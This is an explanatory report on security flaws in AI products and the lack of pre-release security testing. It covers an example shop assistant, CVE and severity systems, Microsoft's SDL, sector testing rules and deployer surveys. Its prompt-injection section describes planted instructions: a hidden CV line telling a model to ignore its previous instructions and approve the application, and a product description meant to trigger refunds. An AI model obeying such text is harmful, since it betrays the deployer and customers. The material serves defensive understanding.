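# Security flaws in AI products and the lack of security testing before release

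## What a security flaw in an AI product is and how it can be found

An AI product is software, sold or released for use, whose main function depends on a machine-learning model, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a system that screens job applications. Like other software, AI products contain security flaws, or vulnerabilities, which are defects in design, code or configuration that an attacker can use to read, change or disrupt things they should not be able to. Careful makers of conventional software search for these defects before a release. Many AI products reach the public without that search, so neither the company that built the product nor the organisation that puts it into use (the deployer) knows which flaws it contains.

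### The layers of an AI product

Suppose an online shop adds a customer-service assistant that answers questions in a chat window on its website, looks up orders and issues refunds. The assistant is built around a model, here a large language model, which takes in text (the prompt) and produces text. Application code shows the chat window, logs customers in and assembles each prompt. The data store holds orders, addresses and past chats. Tools and connectors are the functions the assistant uses to act outside the chat, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. Hosting is the servers, networks and cloud accounts that everything else runs on.

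Engineers call an AI product that acts through tools an agent. Suppose a customer writes to one that a lamp arrived broken. The application code joins that message to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions ("be polite, refund damaged goods"), and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns a request, in a fixed format, to look up order 1182. The code runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then returns a request to refund £40, the code calls the payment tool, and a final call to the model produces a reply for the customer. The model only produces text, and the code around it carries out the requests, so a developer can block a request in that code.

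Several companies may build and run one assistant. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, sets separate duties for developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and "system operators", who embed it in their own infrastructure. One organisation can be both. The shop is an operator, or deployer. If it rents the model from one firm and buys the application from another, it may be unable to inspect either.

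### Vulnerabilities and controls

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public numbering of software flaws, a weakness is a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the shop, confidentiality fails when a stranger reads a customer's address, integrity when someone alters the amount of a refund, and availability when someone takes the assistant offline. An assistant that gives the wrong opening hours has a fault, but the fault is a vulnerability only if it affects security. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, points out that vulnerabilities can enter at any stage, from design to deployment.

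A security control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects an attack. Access controls matter most in the cases that follow, and they have two parts. Authentication establishes who someone is, for instance by a password, and authorisation determines what that person may do. When a customer asks for order 1182, the shop's code should check that the order belongs to the customer's account. Without that check, anyone with a login could read other people's orders by changing the number.

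ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function. A line in the assistant's system prompt such as "refund only the customer's own orders" is a weak way to set such a limit, because the model may not follow it. Code that checks whether the account on the order matches the account in the chat applies the limit the same way every time.

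### Three kinds of flaw

If the shop's data store accepts connections from the internet and has no password, anyone who finds its address can copy every order. This is an ordinary software flaw that does not involve the AI model. Whether it counts as a flaw in the product depends on how it came about. Under the CVE Program's rules, an insecure default setting is usually a vulnerability, but a well-understood change that an authorised user made to a safe default generally is not.

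Prompt injection is an attack specific to models, in which a model follows text as an instruction when it should have handled it as data. It works because the application puts the developer's instructions and outside text into a single prompt, and the model has no firm boundary between the two. David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This form is indirect because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes text that it will later process. In the shop, an outside seller could write a product description containing a hidden instruction to issue refunds, then wait for a customer to ask about the product. Developers can make the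 attack harder, but David C doubts that they will ever rule it out.

Giving a model permissions can also make an ordinary flaw worse. Suppose the shop's refund function pays any sum to any account that the caller names. For years only a dozen employees could call it, so the missing check did little damage. Then a developer connects the function to the assistant, and anyone who opens the chat window can try to reach it. The developer can fix this in a conventional way, by checking the sum and the account against the order or by removing the assistant's permission to call the function.

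Security specialists call a component like the assistant a confused deputy, meaning that it has high privileges and an attacker with low privileges gets it to act on their behalf. According to David C, an attacker could do as much damage this way as with direct access to the assistant's tools. He also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the assistant could see orders only from the customer in the chat. But in practice, agents can accumulate excessive privileges where governance is weak, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026).

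### How people look for flaws

Some methods can find flaws without running the product. In threat modelling, a system's designers work out what an attacker might want from it and how the attacker could get it through each layer. ETSI recommends that they include attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious examples in the training data. It requires them to repeat the exercise when a new setting or configuration option is added. In a code review, a person checks source code that someone else wrote for mistakes. In static analysis, a program scans the code for patterns that often indicate a flaw.

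Other methods test software while it is running. Fuzzing feeds a program many malformed or random inputs until it crashes or behaves unexpectedly. In a penetration test, authorised specialists try to break into a system within a set time and report how they did it. AI red teaming is authorised adversarial testing of a model or an AI product. It covers harmful behaviour as well as security, so a red team might try to make the assistant insult a user or issue unauthorised refunds. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report flaws, usually in a product that is already public.

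| Method | Layers within reach | What it could find in the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | All five, as a design on paper | A refund tool open to every customer |
| Code review | Application code and tools; data-store and hosting settings if the team keeps them in files | The missing check in the refund function |
| Static analysis | The same code and files | A database password written into the source code |
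| Fuzzing | Application code, tools, and the software that runs the data store or the model | A crash from a malformed order number |
| Penetration test | Any layer that the contract covers | The data store with no password |
| AI red teaming | The model; tools and data too, if testers get the complete product | A refund triggered by hidden text |
| Bug bounty | Whatever outsiders can reach and the company's terms allow | Another customer's order, shown on request |

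Reading the code will not reveal how the model reacts to a hostile prompt, because that behaviour comes from a vast set of learned numbers. Conversely, a red team that has only the chat window can work for weeks without noticing that anyone on the internet can query the database. The choice of testers therefore matters too, and ETSI recommends independent testers with technical skills relevant to the AI system being tested.

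### Assessing a product, testing a model, testing security

A security assessment is any review of a product's security, and it doesn't have to include a test. For example, the shop could send the assistant's maker forty questions about encryption and staff training, file the answers, and truthfully report that it had assessed the product.

Testing a model's behaviour covers only one of the five layers of an AI product. Testers might send the model a thousand prompts and count the replies that are false, insulting or dangerous.

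Testing the security of the whole product requires attacking it or inspecting its parts for openings. A tester would open a customer account, try to read another customer's orders through the chat and then by calling the tools directly, plant instructions in a product description, and try to connect to the database from outside. An assistant could do well on the questionnaire and all thousand prompts while its database was open to outsiders.

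ETSI's standard treats these activities separately. Developers must ensure that what they release has been "tested as part of a security assessment process". Operators must test again before deployment, with the developers' support. The standard separately recommends that developers check that a model's outputs do not let anyone reconstruct hidden parts of the model or its training data, or gain unintended influence over the system.

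Surveys are often less exact about how security was tested. The World Economic Forum reports that 64% of organisations assess the security of their AI tools, through either "periodic reviews" or a "one-time assessment", and that the remaining third or so lack a process to "validate" security. These descriptions don't show how many of the 64% had a specialist try to break into the tools.

### CVE numbers, severity scores and the list of exploited flaws

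The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number so that people can refer to it. The number consists of the letters CVE, a year and a sequence number. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and the product's maker is often one of them and has the first opportunity. If a flaw is already public and the maker declines to number it or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme has to decide whether a vulnerability exists, and can direct someone else to assign the number. Flaws that a developer could fix independently should get separate numbers, while a flaw in code shared by several products gets only one. The organisations may not decide whether to assign a number based solely on whether a product uses AI or runs in the cloud.

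A number requires public disclosure, so a flaw gets none if the product's maker repairs it quietly and nobody else publishes it. This is a large gap in the system, and it matters for AI products that run on the maker's own servers, where customers have nothing to install. The CVE Program's rules recommend disclosure if a flaw could cause significant harm or if other parties need to act, and otherwise leave the choice open. Flaws in products that were never publicly available, such as an assistant that a company builds for its own staff, should not receive numbers at all. A short list of CVEs for an AI product may therefore mean that it has few flaws, that few people looked, or that the maker did not publish what people found.

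Most published flaws also carry a severity score, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 with labels from "none" to "critical", according to SecAlerts. The score doesn't measure whether attackers use the flaw. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites figures from Talos, Cisco's threat-research unit, on Microsoft's monthly release for October 2026. The release contained 1,415 advisories, of which Talos counted 85 as critical, and attackers had exploited one of the 1,415. Across the industry, *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for the year by 13 November 2026, and that the share attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. Another tracker counted 48,150 CVEs in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm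 is seeing to people searching code with AI.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers use, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear action that users can take. A failed attack counts as exploitation, even against a decoy system, but scanning for the flaw and researchers' demonstration code do not. In early December 2026, the catalogue held 1,814 entries with repair deadlines, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*.

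US federal agencies now rely on this list more than on severity scores. Under a June 2026 directive, they no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Instead, they consider whether the system is publicly reachable, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack would give partial or total control. Agencies must fix flaws with the most dangerous combinations of these factors within three days. But the catalogue only lists flaws with CVE numbers, so a flaw in the shop's assistant that never gets one cannot appear there, even if criminals exploit it.

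### Unknown weaknesses

An unknown weakness is a vulnerability that neither the maker of a product nor the organisation using it has found, though other people may know about it. Attackers sometimes find a flaw first, and one that they exploit before the vendor knows of it is usually called a zero-day (Greig, 2026).

The maker of an AI product may know about a flaw that the deployer does not. The maker's own testers may have found it, or a researcher may have reported it privately on the understanding that nobody would publish it until a fix was ready. ETSI recommends that developers pass test findings on to operators, but does not require it. The deployer is as exposed as if nobody knew, though the maker could warn it the same day.

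Testing reduces the number of unknown weaknesses but doesn't show that none remain, because testers have limited time and can examine only the layers they have access to. Test results also become outdated when the product changes. If the assistant's maker replaces the model in March, a red-team report from January describes the old model's behavior. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update to an AI system as a new version and repeat the security testing.

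## Pre-release security testing of conventional software

Makers of conventional software also spent years releasing products first and learning of the flaws from attackers. Microsoft responded with the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security tasks for each phase of development that ends with an independent review before release. Poll's *Two decades of secure software development* describes the SDL as the best known method for developing secure software.

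### From the worms of 2001 to a mandatory process

In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, hit Microsoft's products. The security engineer Michael Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms led some customers to reconsider using the company's web server, Internet Information Services (IIS). That October, the security team for .NET, a platform for building applications, showed Howard some bugs it had found. Microsoft paused work on .NET, trained the engineers and had them look for more.

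On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief software architect, sent all employees a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". He told them to put security before features, according to Cherry (2002) in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*. Cherry counted this as the company's third security initiative in a year and thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the company's leadership.

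In February the entire Windows division stopped its normal work and assigned its developers to security, according to Windows Central's *From a Bill Gates memo to an industry practice*. An eWeek timeline lists more than 70 teams that left their projects for training, and in March Microsoft delayed the release of the next server version of Windows. Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps “Many Eyes”* puts the cost at more than $200 million and the number of Windows employees involved at over 13,000.

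This "security push" came late in development only because the server version happened to be nearly finished. In 2004 the security team asked senior executives to make a fuller process mandatory, and they agreed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*). The process applied to software that would handle personal data, run in an organisation or connect to a network. Howard told Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that this covered about 90% of the company's products. Games for very young children were among the exceptions.

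### The stages of the SDL

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), which updates a paper from the previous year, is the fullest early account of the process, written by two of the people who ran it. The process starts with training. Microsoft required yearly training for every engineer whose software fell under the SDL, because new graduates who had studied security tended to know about cryptography but not about buffer overruns. In a buffer overrun, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites whatever lies next to it. An attacker who controls the extra data can sometimes run their own code.

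In the requirements phase, the product team asks a central security team for an advisor, whom Microsoft called the "security buddy". The advisor tells the product team which security milestones it will have to meet, and stays with the project until release. The advisor also warns the product team's managers if the security work falls behind, so that they do not first learn of the problem in the last month before release.

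Threat modelling takes place in the design phase. For each component, the team lists what the component has to protect and the interfaces through which someone could reach it, and estimates how likely each threat is. It then chooses countermeasures and marks the code that needs the closest testing. The designers also record the "attack surface", the parts of the software that outsiders can reach, and switch off features that most users do not need. The team can also add its own release conditions at this stage. For a product under heavy attack, it might release the new version only after a period in which outsiders report no flaws in it.

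Lipner and Howard report that the central team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL, although bug counts understate its effect because it prevents some bugs from being written.

Programmers then write the code under rules meant to prevent known mistakes, such as a rule to use safer functions for handling text. Static analysis tools scan the code for buffer overruns, numbers too large for their allotted space, and variables that the program reads before giving them a value. Testers also fuzz the program's interfaces. This requires building or configuring a fuzzer for each file format and network protocol, but it has often found errors that static analysis missed. The SDL also required manual code review because the tools did not find every error.

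Once the software is complete enough for outside users to try, the team holds a security push. It reviews and attacks the finished version, including code that did not change for this release and that earlier reviews may not have covered.

### How the final security review can stop a release

The central security team carries out the Final Security Review two to six months before the software is finished. The product team fills in a questionnaire and attends an interview. The reviewers recheck bugs that the product team first labelled as security problems and later dismissed, and they test whether newly reported flaws in similar products also affect this one. For a major version, they run a penetration test, sometimes with outside contractors.

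The review gives top management a picture of how well the software is likely to withstand attack, and Lipner and Howard write that it is "not simply a pass/fail exercise". If the reviewers find a pattern of flaws, the product team is supposed to return to the stage that should have caught them, rather than just fix the listed bugs and ship. The SDL uses penetration testing to check whether the earlier work was good enough, and Lipner and Howard say plainly that it is not a way to achieve security.

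Their paper does not describe a formal veto. Under Microsoft's later public guide, *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL* (2010), if the advisor and the product team cannot agree about an unmet requirement, the advisor cannot approve the project and the team cannot release it. The team can then do the missing work or ask executive management to decide, and the executives can overrule the security staff.

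### What the bulletin counts show

Windows Server 2003 was the first Windows version built with most of the process. Gates published before-and-after figures in 2004, and a Microsoft security engineer repeated them on the company's blog. The figures are counts of security bulletins, the notices Microsoft issues when it repairs flaws. For Windows, they include only bulletins rated critical or important.

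| Product | Bulletins without the new process | Bulletins with it | Period compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on the market |
| SQL Server 2000 (database) | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 |
| Exchange 2000 (email server) | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 |

Lipner and Howard make the same comparisons over slightly different periods. They add that the new version of IIS, the web server that had security problems in 2001, had one security bulletin in two years, for a component not installed by default. Naraine gives 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003 but doesn't state the period or severity, so those numbers cannot be compared with the 40 and 9.

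A low count of security bulletins or CVEs may only mean that few people looked for flaws, and one bulletin can cover several flaws. In ESJ's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003), the Windows security specialist Russ Cooper called 2002 "an incredibly quiet year" for versions of Windows already on sale, which had not gone through the new process.

There was also no control group, and Microsoft changed its training, design, default settings, compilers and testing within about two years, so the figures don't isolate the effect of testing. For example, most editions of Windows Server 2003 did not install the new IIS unless an administrator chose to, which reduced the number of exposed machines regardless of code quality. SQL Server and Exchange may look better in the later period partly because outsiders had already found the easier bugs.

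Microsoft also rated the severity of its own bulletins. Its *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) explains, in answer to critics, that the company re-rated the old bulletins because Windows 2000 came out before the "important" rating existed. Re-rating might change whether a few bulletins were counted, but it is unlikely to account for a fall from 40 to 9. Lipner and Howard themselves thought it "premature" to make conclusive claims.

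The process missed some flaws. In July 2003, less than three months after Windows Server 2003 went on sale, Microsoft disclosed a critical flaw in the part of the system that handles requests from other computers. Older versions had the same flaw, and in August the Blaster worm used it to spread among them. In Microsoft's *Q&A* (2010), Lipner said that the newer products had fewer exploitable flaws and that the remaining ones were harder to exploit. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who has spent his career finding flaws in Windows, agreed in 2022 that exploitable bugs had become harder to find, but added that there were now more places to look.

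The evidence is good enough to conclude that Microsoft's server products became harder to attack after the company reorganised its development around security, but not to estimate the size of any single test's effect.

### Where rules make testing compulsory

Microsoft imposed the SDL on itself. In a few industries, outsiders impose security testing.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data, including shops, payment processors and their service providers. These organisations must review custom software for coding flaws before putting it into use. They must also scan their systems for known vulnerabilities at least every three months, and run or commission penetration tests at least once a year and after any significant change. They must fix any exploitable flaws that testers find and repeat the test. The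 card companies enforce the standard mainly through contracts with banks, which pass the duty on to merchants. A small shop that leaves all card handling to a payment provider usually does not need a penetration test.

US law makes medical device manufacturers responsible for security before sale. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, covers "cyber devices", broadly those that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. When manufacturers apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell one, they must submit a plan for handling flaws found later and a list of the software components. They must also have processes that give a "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, as the law is quoted in Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates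 guidance*.

Penetration testing appears in FDA guidance, not in the statute. The agency last revised the guidance on 3 February 2026, according to 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance*. Blue Goat Cyber (2026), a company that sells such tests, says the guidance also includes fuzzing, attack surface analysis, misuse testing and attempts to chain several small flaws together. A test report should state who did the work, how independent they were, how long they had and what they found. The company calls these tests "required", but the guidance only recommends them, as Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance* explains. The binding requirements are in section 524B. In practice, a manufacturer that omits the tests has to persuade the FDA's reviewers by some other means, and it cannot sell the device without clearance.

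UN Regulation 155 does something similar for cars, vans, lorries and buses in the countries that apply it, which include the EU's members, the UK and Japan but not the United States. A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and handle risks throughout a vehicle's life. To get approval for each type of vehicle, it must then assess the risks to the vehicle, put protections in place and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of whether they work. The approval authority or a technical service it appoints also tests a sample vehicle. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer's testing was inadequate. The rule has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024.

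| Rules | Who must act | When they must test | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Organisations that handle card data | Before custom code goes live, then at set intervals | Banks and card companies, by contract |
| Section 524B | Makers of connected medical devices | Before sale, under FDA guidance | FDA |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturers | Before approval of each vehicle type | National approval authority |

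PCI DSS sets the most exact timetable for testing, but it only protects card data, so a company can comply without testing the rest of its software. The medical and vehicle rules leave more to judgement, because reviewers decide what counts as "reasonable assurance" or "sufficient testing".

### What companies do without a legal duty

Most conventional software falls outside these rules. For decades, no law required companies to test the security of products such as accounting software, photo editors or hotel booking systems, and in most of the world that is still true. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will narrow this gap when it fully applies.

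Developers have had plenty of advice on building secure software. Poll cites a 2023 survey that compared 28 methods for secure development. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew on 25 earlier documents, including the SDL, for its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). Poll counts 20 practices in the framework, divided into 43 actions. The practices include setting criteria for security checks, reviewing code, testing the running program and finding the root causes of flaws. The SSDF is voluntary unless a contract or procurement rule requires it.

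In July 2024 NIST published SP 800-218A, a supplement to the SSDF for generative AI. It keeps the SSDF's structure and adds tasks for people who build models or put them into other software. These include checking training data for signs of tampering before using it, restricting access to the model's weights (its learned numbers), and testing models as well as code, with methods that include penetration testing and red teaming. The supplement is voluntary and does not cover how an organisation deploys and operates the finished system.

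The best regular data on software security practice come from the *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, a study published by Black Duck, a security-testing company. Assessors interview companies about their software security work. The 15th edition covers 121 firms and reports how many do each activity.

| Activity | Firms out of 121 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Set up security checkpoints in development | 109 | 90% |
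| Use automated code review tools | 106 | 88% |
| Use external penetration testers | 104 | 86% |
| Make code review mandatory for all projects | 75 | 62% |
| Enforce the checkpoints and track exceptions | 72 | 60% |
| Require security sign-off before release | 69 | 57% |
| Schedule regular penetration tests to cover all applications | 51 | 42% |
| Fuzz the application's own interfaces | 24 | 20% |

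Nearly every firm had checkpoints, but at least 37 of the 109 did not enforce them. The BSIMM text, as reproduced by the Russian compliance service Securitm, allows a security group to collect test results before a release and give its opinion "without trying to stop a project from moving forward". Similarly, 104 firms hired outside penetration testers, but fewer than half as many scheduled tests across their applications, so a customer who hears that a supplier "does penetration testing" learns little about whether anyone tested the product on offer.

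These firms are probably better than average at software security. According to Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), the study began in 2008 with organisations known for effective security programmes, and its participants are companies that use BSIMM to manage such a programme. A business with no security staff has little reason to join. The study also records which activities a firm performs without measuring whether they work, and an eWeek article notes that nobody knows exactly how BSIMM results relate to preventing breaches. In the same article, Gary McGraw, one of the study's founders, said that no firm had ever done all the activities and that he did not advise trying.

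The 16th edition, from early 2026, covers 111 firms and shows much the same gap between having checkpoints and enforcing them. Black Duck (2026) emphasizes growing practices, including a 10% rise in firms that write custom rules to help code review tools catch mistakes typical of AI-generated code. The rise started from a low base, since only 24 of the 121 firms in the previous edition used custom rules of any kind.

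Firms also do not always fix the flaws they find. The *2026 State of Software Security Report* (2026) from Veracode, another testing company, advises firms to choose deliberately which risks to accept, because they can no longer keep up with all of them.

### What made the regime work

The SDL's testers had a good idea of which flaws to look for. Buffer overruns had caused problems for years, and a tool could search millions of lines of code for the patterns that produce them. The industry has since published lists of common flaws, such as the OWASP Top 10 for web applications. Poll considers these lists crucial for training and a starting point for detection, but notes that they are biased towards coding mistakes. It is harder to write a scanner rule for a design flaw, such as a missing permission check that nobody thought of.

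The tests were also repeatable. If a malformed file crashes a program, the tester can save the file and give it to the developer, who tries it again after fixing the bug. This takes little enough effort to do on a huge scale. Poll reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service has found more than 36,000 bugs in over 1,000 open-source projects since 2016. Fuzzing does not find every bug, but people rarely dispute that the bugs it finds are real.

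A repair to ordinary code usually lasts. When a programmer adds a missing length check, it blocks every input that exploited its absence, and the team can rerun the saved test file to detect whether someone has later removed the check. Microsoft also looked for the cause of each reported flaw, then updated its scanning tools or reviewed related code. Engineers can sometimes eliminate a whole class of bug, for instance by switching to a programming language that prevents buffer overruns. No comparable repair exists yet for prompt injection.

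Security work could delay a product only if someone had the authority to insist on it. Lipner and Howard say that the security pushes of 2002 would have been much more difficult without active support from top management, because the pushes disrupted every team's schedule. Howard told Naraine that the order came from Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer.

That kind of gate suited software released every few years. Poll points out that companies that now change a product every week cannot commission a penetration test each time. They therefore rely more on automated checks that run whenever a developer submits code and can reject a change that fails. Black Duck links this automation to a recent rise in the number of firms enforcing their checkpoints.

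## Who tests AI products before deploying them

For conventional software, BSIMM's assessors count individual activities such as code review, fuzzing and penetration testing. The evidence on AI products is less detailed. Surveys of deployers rely on what people say about their own organisations, and studies of the companies that make AI products rely mostly on what those companies choose to publish.

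### A process to assess AI tools

The World Economic Forum conducted the broadest survey, working with the consulting firm Accenture. Between 25 August and 1 October 2025, it surveyed 873 people and kept the answers of the 804, in 92 countries, whom it considered qualified to respond. These respondents included 316 chief information security officers, who run an organisation's security, and 105 chief executives.

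In the World Economic Forum's survey, the share of respondents who said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them" rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. The 64% consists of 40% whose organisations review tools periodically and 24% whose organisations review them once. Another 29% said no and 7% did not know. The Forum counts both of these groups when it writes that about a third have no process, so some of that third may have a process that the respondent did not know about.

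The rise is large, but part of it could come from a different mix of respondents, since the Forum does not say it surveyed the same organisations each year.

An organisation can answer yes without having tested its tools, because an assessment need not include a test. It may also skip its assessment process for an urgent purchase, or give nobody the authority to stop a deployment over the findings, much as many BSIMM firms had checkpoints but did not enforce them.

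### Organisations that suffered a breach

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts a yearly IBM-sponsored study of data breaches. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM (2026). More than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40% of all 602 organisations used access controls on AI models and data.

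ComplexDiscovery, a publication for legal and data specialists, examines the study closely in *Policy without control* (2026). It explains that the "proper" controls are role-based access, in which a person's job determines what they may do, and multifactor authentication, in which a user needs a second proof of identity as well as a password.

The 92% figure comes only from organisations that had suffered a breach. Without a comparison group of organisations that used AI and had no breach, the study can't show how common weak access controls are in general, or how much good ones reduce the risk.

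IBM's percentages allow a rough comparison within the sample. About 126 organisations had an AI-related breach, and about 10 of those had proper access controls. If the 40% measures the same thing, about 230 of the remaining 476 had them, or nearly half. The gap could exist because access controls work, or because people judge their controls more harshly after an attacker has got past them.

ComplexDiscovery lists further limits. The researchers did not draw a random sample, so the figures have no margin of error. They say the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, so the true picture might be worse than the figures show. They did not check whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that took part. IBM also sells identity and encryption products of the kind the findings favour.

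ComplexDiscovery reports that the study put the use of adversarial testing, or red teaming, of AI at 25%, up from 22% a year earlier. This may overstate the practice, because the figure may cover only organisations with an AI governance policy. ComplexDiscovery lists it alongside regular audits for unsanctioned AI, which it says fell from 34% to 29%, and IBM (2025) gave the 34% as a share of organisations with such a policy, not of the whole sample. Only 32% of the 2026 sample had a finished policy, so if the red-teaming figure also covers only those organisations, it amounts to about 8% of the total.

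The study also conflicts with the Forum's account of rapid improvement, because the share of organisations with a strict approval process for AI deployments fell from 45% to 38%. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) describes this process as a requirement for approval from the IT department. Approval is not the same as assessment, and both surveys may have sampled different kinds of organisations from one year to the next. The two results leave it unclear whether checks before deployment are becoming more common.

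Checks before deployment also miss tools that nobody submits for checking. In IBM's study, 43% of organisations had a security incident involving "shadow AI" (AI tools that staff use without approval), up from 20% a year earlier. An organisation could truthfully tell the Forum that it has a checking process while its employees paste customer records into a chatbot unknown to its security team.

### Buyers and their suppliers

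Most organizations that deploy AI buy at least part of it from someone else. IBM found similar rates of security incidents for open-source AI and AI from outside vendors, which suggests that buying from a vendor does not by itself make AI safer. Buyers therefore need to know what the vendor tested.

Few organisations seem to insist on proof of security testing before they deploy a vendor's tools. In *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (2026), Lagonsin describes a survey of 450 security professionals for Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. It found that 75% of organisations ranked third-party software as a top risk, but 86% deployed vendor tools without such proof.

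The 86% covers vendor software in general, not just AI. It is also unclear whether these organisations do this routinely or have done it at some point. And a vendor may have tested its product thoroughly without giving the buyer proof. Cobalt has an interest in the result, since buyers who demand proof create work for penetration testers. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* says that a separate firm, Emerald Research, ran the survey. The Cyentia Institute independently analysed only the other half of Cobalt's report, the penetration test results.

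Nearly all the respondents' organisations (97%) were adding AI to their own software and services, so companies that buy AI products often make them too. One in five respondents reported a security incident involving a large language model in the past year, while 18% were unsure whether one had occurred and 19% preferred not to answer.

In a World Economic Forum survey of 105 chief executives, 70% of those who rated their organisation's cyber resilience as high involved security staff in purchasing, and 59% assessed the security maturity of suppliers. Among those who rated it insufficient, both figures were 31%. Both groups are small, since each is only part of the 105. Assessing a supplier's maturity means looking at the company, and may not involve examining the product.

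### The UK government's figures

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) is independent of vendors and covered businesses and charities between August and December 2025. According to a summary on nibusinessinfo, an official advice site for businesses in Northern Ireland, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Of those, only 24% had cyber security measures in place to manage its risks.

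That is far below the Forum's 64%, even though "measures" could include something as simple as a rule about what staff may type into a chatbot. The difference is partly due to who answered. The Forum mostly asked senior executives, hundreds of them at organisations large enough to employ a chief information security officer, while very small firms dominate the UK totals. The law firm Alston & Bird puts the share of all businesses that reported a breach at 43%, almost the same as the 42% for the smallest size group and well below the 69% for large businesses. The UK figure also includes businesses that were only considering AI and may have had nothing to protect yet.

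An earlier survey for the same department gave a somewhat better result. IFF Research (2025) found that 47% of surveyed businesses that used AI or planned to had no security practices specifically for AI, although 90% had at least one general governance or risk-management arrangement. A company's risk register or security policy may not cover its AI products, such as a chatbot on its website.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
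|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 804 executives and other specialists | A process to assess AI tools before deployment | 64% |
| IBM | 602 breached organisations | Access controls on AI models and data | 40% |
| IBM | The same, or only those with an AI policy | Adversarial testing of AI | 25% |
| Cobalt | 450 security professionals | Deploying vendor tools without proof of testing | 86% |
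| DSIT | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | Security measures for AI risks | 24% |
| IFF Research | UK businesses using or planning to use AI | No security practices specific to AI | 47% |

Of the figures here, only IBM's figure for adversarial testing counts tests of AI, and it doesn't separate tests before deployment from tests afterwards. The surveys give good reason to think that many organisations deploy AI without testing its security, but they don't give a reliable percentage.

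### What the makers of 30 agents publish

A deployer that does no testing might be relying on a maker that did. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined what the makers of agents disclose. Its 95 initial candidates came mainly from asking chatbots to search the web. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things outside the chat and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and show some sign of influence, such as 10,000 searches, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had signed certain safety commitments.

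Thirty agents qualified by the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications such as Claude Code, five worked mainly through a web browser or the user's device, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, and a second person checked every entry. They used only public material, including documentation, demonstrations and company websites, and did not test the agents. Before publication, they gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, and four gave substantive comments.

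The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Other kinds of assurance were much easier to find.

| What the researchers looked for | Agents for which they found it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Compliance with an outside standard | 25 |
| Bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programme | 18 |
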